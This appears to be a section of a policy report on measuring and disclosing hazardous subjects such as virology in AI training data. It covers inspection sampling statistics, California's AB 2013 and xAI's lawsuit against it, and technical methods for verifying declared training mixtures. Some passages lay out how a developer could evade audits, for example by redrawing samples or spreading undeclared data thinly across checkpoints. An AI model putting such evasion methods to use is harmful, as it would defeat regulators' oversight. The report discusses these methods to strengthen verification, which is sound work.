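A sample of 4,000 is large enough to test a limit of 4% or 5%, but not to find a subject as rare as virology usually is. Suppose a share *p* of the items in a dataset concerns a subject, and an inspector draws *n* items at random. The average number of hits is *n* × *p*. Each item misses the subject with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that every item misses it is:

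chance of no hits = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−n × p)

The table shows the results for 4,000 items, assuming that the inspector recognises every relevant item.

| True share | Average number of hits | Chance of no hits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 40 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 0.05% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 96% |

A dataset with 5% harmful content would pass the final manual check, which allows up to 160 hits, only about 0.2% of the time. At 0.05%, the virology share in the hypothetical Model A, the inspector would find nothing in more than one in eight samples. At 0.01%, finding nothing would be the most likely result.

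A sample with no hits still sets an upper limit on the share. The usual method is to find the share at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time. This is where e^(−n × p) = 0.05, so *n* × *p* equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. Rearranged, this gives a simple rule:

sample size needed ≈ 3 ÷ share of concern

If a sample of 4,000 items contains nothing harmful, the share of harmful items in the full data is probably below 0.075% (3 ÷ 4,000). To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful item, an inspector needs to sample about 6,000 items if the share is 0.05%, 30,000 if it is 0.01% and 300,000 if it is 0.001%. The standard allows no harmful items in fine-tuning data, but a clean sample of the 1,000 items that assessors may check shows only that the share is probably below 0.3%.

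Estimating the share of harmful content in a dataset takes a much larger sample than detecting that some is present. If an inspector finds two harmful items in a sample of 4,000, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.006% to 0.18%, a thirtyfold range. Estimating the share to within about a fifth requires finding roughly 100 harmful items, which means sampling 200,000 items if the share is 0.05%. At two minutes per item, reading 4,000 items would take about 130 hours and reading 200,000 would take almost 6,700, more than three years of work for one person.

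The automated check covers a tenth of Model A's data, or 1.5 trillion tokens. About 750 million of those are on virology, so the check would not miss the subject by chance alone. Its limit is the classifier's error rate, since even a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items would use up half of the 2% allowance.

Sampling is useful to a regulator because the required sample hardly depends on the size of the dataset. Inspecting 15 trillion tokens takes no more reading than inspecting 300 billion. But the amount of harmful content that could escape notice grows with the dataset. If 4,000 passages drawn evenly across Model A's 15 trillion tokens contained no virology, the data could still include about 11 billion tokens of it. With the same result, Model B's 300 billion tokens could include only about 225 million.

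A developer that draws its own sample could also keep redrawing until it gets a clean one and report only that. With a 0.05% share in its data, this would take about seven attempts on average. The regulator should therefore choose the items, or at least the random numbers that select them, after the developer has fixed the dataset.

### Items, tokens and percentages

The Chinese standards count "items" without defining them. If each document is an item, long papers count for too little. If Model B's virology papers and web pages had the same average lengths as those in Olmo 3's data, Model B's data would contain about 6 million virology papers and almost 290 million web pages. Virology would make up 20% of the tokens but only about 2% of the documents. Model B would pass the final manual check even if China added virology to its list of harms, because an inspector would find only about 86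 virology papers in a sample of 4,000 documents.

An inspector could avoid this by choosing 4,000 tokens at random and reading the passage around each one. About 800 of those passages would be about virology, so Model B would clearly fail.

Even when measured in tokens, a percentage limit allows more restricted content in a larger dataset. A 4% limit would allow Model A to train on 600 billion tokens of virology but would prevent Model B from training on 60 billion. Like a disclosure, a limit would have to account for the total number of tokens.

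## California's disclosure law and the xAI lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Three days before the law took effect, xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, sued to block it. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), lawyers who support the law, call the case the first challenge to a transparency law for the AI industry. The case is the best evidence so far of which facts about training data a developer will fight to keep secret, and of whether American courts will protect that secrecy.

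### Twelve topics

California's disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), is now section 3111 of the California Civil Code. It applies to any generative AI system released since January 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay for it. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets that addresses at least twelve topics, few of which concern hazardous subjects.

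| Topic | What an answer could reveal about a hazardous subject |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | The publishers of licensed virology journals, if the developer names them |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | An intention to build a biology tool |
| Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers | The total, but not the amount on any subject |
| Types of data points | Probably no more than "scientific text" |
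| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | Nothing |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Nothing |
| Whether the data includes personal information | Nothing |
| Whether the data includes aggregate consumer information | Nothing |
| Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why | The existence of a filter for hazardous biology |
| When the developer collected the data | Very little |
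| When the developer first used each dataset | Whether a specialised dataset is a recent addition |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | Nothing about its subject |

On paper, two of these topics go further than the EU's public summary. A European provider only has to tick a box to report that it used licensed data, while California asks for the sources or owners of all datasets, including licensed ones. A full answer from the developer of the hypothetical Model B would name the publishers that licensed virology journals to it. California also asks for the purpose of any data cleaning, so a developer that had filtered out hazardous biology would have to mention it in some form.

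The law also covers smaller models because it has no compute threshold. Model B probably used too little training compute for the EU to require a summary, but California would require one from its developer as soon as the public could use the model. The law might also cover models that generate DNA or protein sequences, because the statute's definition of generative AI, which Goodwin (2025) quotes, includes systems that generate synthetic content resembling their training data and gives text, images, video and audio only as examples.

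Fine-tuning can also trigger the duty to disclose. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a developer must post a summary for any update that materially changes how a system works or performs. A company that trained an open model on a few hundred million tokens of hazardous biology and released the result would probably have to describe that data. In the EU, the same company would usually not have to, because its modification would use far too little compute.

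The law doesn't require a summary for systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity", systems solely for operating aircraft, or defence systems available only to federal bodies. The first exemption matters for hazardous subjects because a model trained heavily on ways to break into computers, and sold only to help companies defend themselves, could fall outside the law.

AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to do so. Sokhansanj noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (January 2026) that the Attorney General had issued no guidance on how detailed a "high-level summary" must be.

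### What the companies have posted

OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries without going to court. Sokhansanj describes both as general, especially OpenAI's. According to Popular AI, OpenAI sorts the data for all its systems into a few broad categories, including public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also says it began collecting data around 2018.

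xAI posted its own document on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It also uses broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. The company told the court that this was a limited disclosure, made as a precaution, which reveals no trade secrets.

Readers cannot infer from categories this broad that a model trained heavily on any subject. The developers of Model A and Model B could both truthfully write "public web pages and licensed material". Under OpenAI's approach, readers also cannot tell whether the company added specialised text between one model and the next. Its European summaries at least cover named models and give a size range for each kind of data.

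### xAI's case against the law

xAI asked a federal court to suspend enforcement of California's disclosure law against it until the case ends (*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). It claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning and refining them, are trade secrets. California and federal law define a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret.

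xAI gave a separate reason for each kind of information:

- **Sources.** Rivals would immediately acquire whatever they lacked. Many developers of a legal model might use court websites, for example, while one that also used the legal site Justia could gain an edge.
- **Sizes.** A rival could compare xAI's datasets with its own and look for gaps to fill.
- **Cleaning methods.** They show which data xAI thinks improves a model most.

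xAI also claimed its training mixture as a trade secret, including how it balances public with private sources and text with images and audio. To show that it protects these secrets, the company described confidentiality agreements and rules that limit employees to the datasets they need for a project, for as long as they need them.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. xAI argued that a secret loses all its value when published, so forcing a company to disclose it amounts to taking it. It also said that it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, before the bill existed, and that the law gives companies no way to mark information as confidential.

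This last complaint would not apply to every transparency law. Sokhansanj points out that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. He also thinks applying AB 2013 to models released before it passed could strengthen the property claim, because courts ask what confidentiality a company could reasonably expect when it developed the information. A duty to report hazardous subjects that covered only future models would avoid that weakness.

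xAI's second objection rests on the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's choice of what to leave out as well as what to say. The company argued that the law compels it to publish particular content. It therefore asked for strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, under which a state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. xAI maintained that consumers care how a model performs, which its own published test results already show them, and that only competitors could use a list of datasets.

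The third objection is that AB 2013 is vague. It does not define "dataset" or "data point", so xAI asked whether it must list individual websites or could refer to public information on the internet. It said it could not tell whether a summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". That uncertainty matters just as much to a regulator looking for hazardous data, because a list of websites and publishers might reveal a concentration of virology data, while a general reference to the internet would not.

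xAI did draw one helpful line. It claimed that the topics on intellectual property, personal information and cleaning would take its trade secrets only if they required more than a "yes" or "no".

### Judge Bernal's reasons

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He decided only whether xAI had shown that it would probably win, not whether the law is constitutional. PPC Land (2026) reports that he rejected the state's argument that xAI had no right to sue, because California would not rule out action against the company over its brief disclosure.

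The property claim failed because xAI gave too little detail. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own were unique, meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned by distinctive methods. It had also conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI can still try to prove its claim with specific evidence.

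On free speech, the judge first considered who receives the information. In the federal courts of the western states, a law that makes a company speak directly to the public normally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found that the summaries probably are commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* quotes his example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model trained on "certain medical data or scientific information". This passage is the most useful to anyone who wants developers to disclose the subjects their models are trained on, because it treats those subjects as ordinary facts about a product.

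He then applied an intermediate test, named after the 1980 case *Central Hudson*, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a description of training data. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point once both sides had produced more evidence.

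xAI's vagueness claim was weaker. The judge noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint and that the statute follows "high-level summary" with a precise list. He left some questions open, including whether the law covers all data used in developing a model or only the data used to train it.

The judge's reasoning would support a law requiring public reports on hazardous subjects in training data less strongly than it supports AB 2013. He treated AB 2013's summaries as commercial speech because they inform a buyer's choice, but the main danger from a model with extensive virology knowledge falls on people who never use it. A company choosing a model for its staff might want to know how much of the training data was virology, to limit its own liability, but most customers would not. A developer could also argue that "hazardous" is a contested judgement about text rather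 than a plain fact. The state could cite a stronger interest, preventing mass harm, but might have to meet a stricter legal test. Reporting the figures confidentially to a regulator would probably avoid much of this difficulty, because the judge distinguished laws that make companies address the public from laws that make them report to the government.

### The appeal

xAI took the refusal to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Its opening brief, filed in May, called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In a reply in September, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

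California answered in July that the summaries are factual statements about a product and that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state calling the summaries "classic commercial speech".

Outside groups have mostly backed the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and organisations, compares the summary to an ingredient label. It wants the court to apply the test for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, which is more lenient than the one Judge Bernal used. The Knight Institute at Columbia University makes a similar argument (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Its support is notable because a free-speech organisation might have been expected to side with xAI.

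Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI reports that one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law's twelve topics are a minimum, so the answer affects how much more a state could demand, including subject shares.

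The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November. The district court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime. Whitmer and Rashkovich warn that a win for xAI on free speech grounds would become a model for challenging SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and later transparency laws. In a March brief to the Supreme Court, xAI (2026) argued that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech has "no limiting principle".

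### What rivals could learn from a mixture

Apart from the legal question, it is unclear how much a rival would gain from seeing a developer's mixture. Wettig and colleagues found that the proportions affect performance, but any well-funded rival can look for good ones as Ai2 did, by training many small models on different mixtures. The best proportions also depend on what else is in the data and which abilities the developer wants, so copying a mixture would save a rival only some of these experiments. Ai2 has published its own mixture in full, which further reduces the value of anyone else's.

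xAI's argument is stronger for sources than for proportions. Proportions are easy to imitate but also fairly easy to discover, while a rival that has never thought of a particular archive gains something definite from learning its name. A report on hazardous subjects needs no sources, so it could leave out the most valuable secret.

A rival that saw an exact virology share might still be able to guess how strongly the developer favours science. Suppose virology makes up 1% of all science text and the developer keeps that ratio. If science is 4.1% of its training data, as in the web pages that Wettig and colleagues measured, virology is about 0.04%. If the developer has raised science to 25%, virology rises to 0.25%. The rival's guess would be unreliable, because a filter for hazardous biology would lower the virology share and a few licensed journals would raise it.

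### Copyright claims and small developers

Developers may fear copyright holders more than rivals. Mondaq suggests that the Californian summaries could give copyright plaintiffs information they have struggled to obtain from developers in court. Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI's Lawsuit* shows that some of the law's supporters have a stake in the outcome. The Center, which publishes the magazine, filed a brief in favour of the law and has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft since 2024 for using its articles without permission.

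A subject share is much less useful to a plaintiff than a list of sources, because it does not identify authors or publishers. It could matter in fields where a few companies own most of the specialised writing. A virology publisher that learned that Model B had trained on 60 billion tokens of virology would have good reason to ask where they came from. For a general model like Model A, where virology is 0.05% of the data, a publisher would learn almost nothing it could not already assume.

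Small developers have a different complaint. AB 2013 applies to individuals as well as companies, with no minimum size and no general exemption for open-weight models, whereas compute thresholds exclude small firms by design. It also covers models released since 2022, and xAI says that older models cost more to document. A firm that adapts someone else's model may have less to do, because the statute covers data "used by the developer", which suggests that the firm need describe only the data it added. Such a firm could also measure how much of its data concerns a hazardous subject at little cost, because a classifier could process its small datasets quickly. The main cost would be finding a qualified person to check the results.

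### Developers that disclose more

Some developers, such as Ai2 and the Arc Institute, go far beyond California's requirements and publish all their training data. Their example shows that full disclosure is feasible, but because both are non-profits, it is weak evidence that a company competing for customers could do the same.

Full release also allows discoveries that a summary would not. Whitmer and Rashkovich recall that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset behind one of the first popular image generators, which was possible only because the dataset was open. A developer that had unknowingly trained on the same material could have answered all twelve of California's questions honestly without revealing that the material was there. Hazardous biology data that a developer had overlooked would also go unreported.

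Commercial developers, by contrast, have been disclosing less. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies out of 100 on what they disclose, gave an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the areas where the companies were most secretive. IBM was the exception with 95, while xAI scored 14. IBM's result is better evidence than Ai2's that a business can disclose a lot, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may value documentation more than the public does. The scores came out in December 2025, before AB 2013 took effect, so they do not show whether the law has changed what companies disclose.

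### A yes or no, a range or an exact share

A report on a hazardous subject could take several forms, which differ in what they reveal to a regulator and to a rival. These would be the answers for Model A, Model B and a version of Model A with ten times as much virology text.

| Form of report | Model A | Model A with ten times the virology | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the data include virology? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
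| Is the virology share above 1%? | No | No | Yes |
| Virology tokens, in tenfold ranges | 1 to 10 billion | 10 to 100 billion | 10 to 100 billion |
| Exact virology tokens and share | 7.5 billion (0.05%) | 75 billion (0.5%) | 60 billion (20%) |

A yes-or-no disclosure would burden developers least, and it is the only form that xAI has suggested would not take its trade secrets. Asking whether the data included virology is useless, because any large collection of web pages includes some. Asking whether virology's share exceeds 1% would identify Model B but miss the tenfold increase in Model A. A better question is whether the developer filtered out hazardous biology. Developers know the answer without measuring anything, and several have disclosed it voluntarily. But the answer would not distinguish a developer that removed 1% of the relevant text from one that removed nearly all of it.

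Ranges convey much more with little extra burden, if they apply to the right quantity. If a developer reported its total tokens and its virology share separately, each in a tenfold range, the two uncertainties would multiply. A total of 10 to 100 trillion tokens and a share of 0.01% to 0.1% could mean anything from 1 billion to 100 billion virology tokens. A single tenfold range for the virology tokens would be ten times as precise, and it would not reveal the size of the whole dataset, which a rival would need to work out virology's share.

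Developers already accept ranges in some form. AB 2013 allows them for the number of data points, and xAI's European summary for Grok 4.5 places its training text in the highest range. xAI may not have done so willingly, since the EU can fine companies that refuse, but the disclosure makes it harder to argue that a broad range gives away a valuable secret.

An exact share would be the most burdensome figure to disclose, because it shows rivals how a developer weights its data and takes much more work to measure. Reading 1,000 flagged documents, as in the earlier example of a rare subject, takes about 33 hours at two minutes each and gives the share to within about a fifth. Getting within a twentieth would take roughly 18,000 documents, or about 600 hours, and the result would still depend on how many hazardous documents the classifier had missed. An exact figure is also the easiest to prove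 wrong, which would worry a developer's lawyers. Reporting a tenfold range requires reading only the 1,000 documents, unless the estimate falls close to a boundary, and a rule could let developers in that case report both neighbouring ranges.

California could add such a range as a thirteenth topic, but no one has proposed this in the debate over AB 2013. PPC Land compares the law with a federal bill, the Senate's TRAIN Act of July 2025, which would make developers disclose their use of copyrighted works but does not cover hazardous subjects.

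## Checking a claimed training mixture

A disclosure rule depends on developers reporting accurate figures. If the developer of the hypothetical Model B declared its 240 billion tokens of web pages but left out its 60 billion tokens of virology, a regulator would need a way to find out. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers could in theory already back up claims about their mixtures with verifiable evidence, but typically made general claims that nobody could check.

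A regulator has to establish both whether the developer trained on the data it declared and whether it also trained on anything else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains on a private collection first and on the declared data afterwards, which would make its declaration true but misleading. For hazardous subjects, undeclared data matters more, because a developer has little reason to lie about ordinary web pages.

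### What a tokenizer reveals

In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated training mixtures without the developers' help by using the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Many companies publish their tokenizers, even for closed models, so that customers can work out what a query will cost.

Most language models use byte-pair encoding tokenizers. To build one, a program splits a large sample of text into single bytes (one per letter in English), counts every pair of neighbours and merges the most common pair into a new token. It then recounts and merges again, often 100,000 times or more. The merge rules are listed in order, so they show which pairs were most common in the sample. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge was a semicolon followed by a line break, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of code.

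Every merge therefore gives a clue about the mixture. When the program merged a pair, that pair must have been at least as common as any other:

sum over categories (category share × frequency of the merged pair) ≥ sum over categories (category share × frequency of any other pair)

For example, suppose a sample contains only English prose and code, and that *c* is the share of code. The letters "h" and "e" appear side by side 24 times per 1,000 pairs in prose and 4 times in code. Two spaces in a row appear 40 times in code and never in prose. If the program merged the two spaces before "he", then:

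40c ≥ 24(1 − c) + 4c, so c ≥ 0.40

Suppose it also merged "he" before the pair made of a semicolon and a line break, which appears 14 times in code and never in prose. Then 24(1 − c) + 4c ≥ 14c, so *c* is at most 0.71. Together, these two merges put the share of code between 40% and 71%, and thousands more would narrow the range.

Outsiders don't have the text the company used, so Hayase and colleagues took the frequencies from public samples of each category. Because the samples differ slightly from the real text, some of the inequalities contradict each other. The researchers therefore used a linear program, a standard method for optimizing under such constraints, to find the shares that violated the inequalities least in total. Solving it for a commercial tokenizer took up to a day.

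### How accurate the estimates are

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, 100 for each setting. They report the logarithm of the mean squared error, which the table converts into percentage points. The logarithm was −3.74 for the hardest setting, the last in the table.

| Mixture | Typical error of the method | Typical error of a random guess |
|---|---|---|
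| 5 languages | 0.02 points | 20 points |
| 112 languages | 0.01 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 points | 20 points |
| 5 sources (web, books, Wikipedia, code, academic papers) | 1.3 points | 20 points |

The method works best for languages because their vocabularies differ, whereas books and Wikipedia share most of their words and use them at only slightly different rates. Accuracy also depends on having samples similar to the text the tokenizers had seen. Estimating the frequencies for ten languages from Wikipedia instead of that kind of web text raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

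They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. These are three of the estimates, in percent. The Claude tokenizer is the one Anthropic used for its first two generations of models.

| Tokenizer | Code | Languages other than English | English web pages | Books | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 3.2 | 27.3 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Claude | 57.5 | 3.7 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
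| GPT-NeoX | 15.2 | 2.7 | 43.7 | 26.3 | 12.1 |

The method also estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, and 47% for Mistral NeMo. Some estimates match the companies' own statements, such as 99% English for GPT-2. But the 0.2% estimate for academic papers in GPT-3.5 is smaller than the method's typical error for English sources, so it is barely distinguishable from zero or 1%.

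A developer may also train the tokenizer on different text from the model. Meta reported that 82% of the pretraining data for its first LLaMA model came from two web collections and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues estimated 11% web pages and 23% books from the tokenizer, and they suspect that Meta built it on a different mixture. Some developers reuse another model's tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer includes all 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, and several open models use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. Even a tokenizer built on a faithful sample doesn't reflect data that the developer added later, such as the specialised papers used in annealing. A developer can also keep its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

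### Why small shares are out of reach

A virology share of 0.01% is less than a hundredth of the typical error for English sources. It would probably be undetectable even with perfect samples, because so little text hardly affects the merge order. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the last entries in a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens appear about once in 2.5 million tokens. Suppose a technical term makes up one in 1,000 tokens of virology papers and appears nowhere else. If virology is 0.01% of the text, the term appears once in 10 million tokens, which is too rare to enter the vocabulary. In Model B, where virology is 20%, it would appear once in 5,000 tokens and rank among the top 400 or so entries. An outsider could therefore catch Model B's developer if the developer had built its own tokenizer on its own data.

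Newer work makes finer estimates, but not of small shares. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common each token was from its position in the vocabulary. These estimates can then be added up for any group of tokens. The paper tests the method on SmolLM, an open model whose public tokenizer data is 87.3% educational web pages, 11.1% synthetic textbooks and 1.6% Python code. The average error for these shares was about 6%, compared with 9% for the method of Hayase and colleagues. The smallest share is still about 160 times larger than 0.01%. A regulator could use the method to look for suspiciously common virology terms, but some of those would come from news and encyclopedias.

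Outsiders can also estimate the mixture by sampling the model's output. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) prompted models with single random tokens, collected 2,048 passages from each and used a classifier to sort them by source. For models trained on four or seven known sources, the estimates were close to the true proportions for most sources. If virology made up 0.01% of the training data and the output matched that share, 2,048 passages would include an average of 0.2 about virology, and the classifier's false positives would far outnumber them. Later training also changes a chatbot's writing, so it no longer resembles the pretraining data. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) takes a similar approach and describes its estimates as preliminary.

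### Tests for particular texts

A copyright holder usually wants to know whether a model trained on a particular book, not what share of the data was fiction. Membership tests are designed to answer that question. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced one called Min-K% Prob, which examines the words in a text to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few words with very low probabilities, which are less common in text from the training data.

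These tests are unreliable because a model can predict a text well without having seen it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that a model may generalise from related expressions, common phrases or familiar structures, so texts inside and outside the training data can look alike. It proposes correcting for how uncertain the model was at each word. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many membership tests did little better than chance when developers had removed duplicates from the training data, as they commonly do.

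Even a perfect membership test would not show what share of a model's training data covers a given subject, because it only shows whether a text the tester already has was in that data. If a regulator tested 100,000 virology papers and found that 40% were in the training data, those 40,000 papers would contain 320 million tokens at 8,000 tokens each. That total would be a rough minimum, because the model could have trained on each paper several times and on any number of papers, lecture notes and forum posts that the regulator didn't test. With real tests, the regulator would also have to correct for wrong answers, and error rates are hard to measure when nobody outside the company knows what the model was trained on.

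### Checking the developer's training records

A regulator can learn far more if the developer hands over its records. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a procedure for this. The developer gives a verifier the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. Developers save checkpoints anyway, in case a run crashes. The verifier then checks whether this data could really have produced this model:

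1. **Fixed starting point.** The developer must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. This prevents the developer from picking a convenient starting point, or from inventing a second dataset afterwards that appears to lead to the same model.
2. **Recent memories.** Models briefly do better on text they have just seen. The verifier takes 1% of the data between two checkpoints and checks that the model's advantage on it appears at the right checkpoint.
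3. **Size of each step.** The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and looks for unusual jumps.
4. **Retraining.** The verifier repeats the training between a few checkpoints, including any suspicious ones, and compares the results. Small differences are normal because chips do not round numbers identically every time.

Choi and colleagues played the role of the dishonest developer and tested the procedure mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens.

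| False claim | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two training runs presented as one | Joined the first half of one run to the second half of another | Caught: the weights jumped, and the model had no memory of the earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints | Calculated intermediate versions instead of training them | Caught: the memory pattern was missing |
| More data than declared | Added 50% more web text, or 5% code, between two checkpoints | Caught by the jump in the weights and by retraining, but not by the memory test |
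| Less data than declared | Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | The memory test flagged it, and retraining could confirm it |

The checks other than retraining use about 1.3% as much compute as the original run. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, that compute would cost about $90,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental prices. Retraining adds compute in proportion to how much of the run the verifier repeats. The memory effect was clearer in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 1 billion parameters.

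The memory test can detect data that the developer declared but did not use, but not data that the developer left undeclared, because the verifier doesn't have that text to test. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places, so it could not yet find a copyright violation or a planted backdoor.

Whether the check could find hidden virology data depends on how the developer spreads that data across training. Suppose Model A's developer secretly trains on 67.5 billion virology tokens beyond its declared data, raising the virology share tenfold, to about 0.5%. Suppose it also saves 1,000 checkpoints, one after every 15 billion declared tokens.

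| Where the developer hides the text | Extra text in each affected segment | What the verifier would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of the 1,000 segments | 45% | Probably a clear jump in the weights |
| 100 of them | 4.5% | A smaller jump, and a 95% chance that 30 randomly chosen segments include an affected one |
| All of them | 0.45% | A difference in every segment, but less than a tenth of the smallest addition in the experiments |

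The developer's best way to hide the text is to spread it thinly, and nobody has shown that retraining can distinguish such a small addition from normal variation between chips. Virology papers may also be harder to tell apart from web pages than code is.

The procedure also has practical limits. The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, and the developer has to reveal its data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Their method of fixing the data order does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data during training.

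### Newer ways to check training records

In proof of learning, an earlier and related idea, a developer saves checkpoints as evidence that it trained a model, and a verifier repeats parts of the training to check. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts that researchers later found ways to forge records that passed the check using less computation than honest training. Choi and colleagues designed their procedure to stop the forgeries known in 2023. *SciCheck* reduces storage by recording a single fingerprint for the checkpoints in each pass through the data and keeping only the segments that the verifier selects. *OVIG* (2026) compares the updates to the weights instead of the finished weights and allows for ordinary numerical differences.

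*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most ambitious recent system. Its software records a small fingerprint of the model and a hash of the data used at every training step, rather than saving occasional full checkpoints. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can change a record later without breaking the chain. A verifier repeats a few randomly chosen steps. A developer that inserts false steps must either change many weights, which is easier to notice, or leave a mark in the fingerprint.

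Suppose the verifier repeats one step in 1,000. If the developer falsified 3,000 steps, the chance of catching none of them would be about 5%, but if it falsified only 10, the chance would be 99%. The verifier can reduce this chance by repeating more steps.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the same slowdown would increase a chip bill of about $7 million by as much as $1.3 million. Llama-3-70B is 35 times as large as the largest model they tested.

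The system can certify both that a text was in the training data and that it was not, which earlier methods could not do reliably. However, it checks for exact text, so it would miss a paraphrase or translation of a virology paper. A verifier would still have to run a classifier over the data to learn what share of it covers a given subject. The faster version also depends on deliberately obscured software that runs on the developer's own computers and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy or alter the software. That may be reasonable for researchers who want to compare results fairly, but it is a much bolder assumption about a large company with a commercial reason to cheat.

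### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing anything about the private inputs beyond the result. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that uses these proofs. The developer publishes hashes of its dataset and final weights, plus a proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. An outsider can later request any calculation on the data. The developer runs it privately and publishes the answer with a proof that it used the same dataset.

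To check what share of the training data covers a subject such as virology, the calculation would run a classifier to count virology tokens. The developer would reveal nothing about the data except its size and this count. The system also reveals the model's architecture, and it cannot show that the data is genuine or harmless.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested proofs of training on small image classifiers and a film recommender system. Proving one training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Auditing whether 1,020 flower photographs included a copyrighted image cost $108.

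At that price, checking every document in Model A's dataset would cost almost $2 billion if its documents were as long as the average web page in Olmo 3's data, compared with about $4.4 million for the training run at Heim and Koessler's prices. Estimating a share of 0.05% to within about a fifth of its value would take a sample of 200,000 documents, and a proof for them would cost about $20,000 at 10 cents each. A text classifier might cost more per document than the image comparison did, but this is one of the few zero-knowledge audits that looks affordable at a large scale. The proof would show only what was in the dataset that the developer had hashed.

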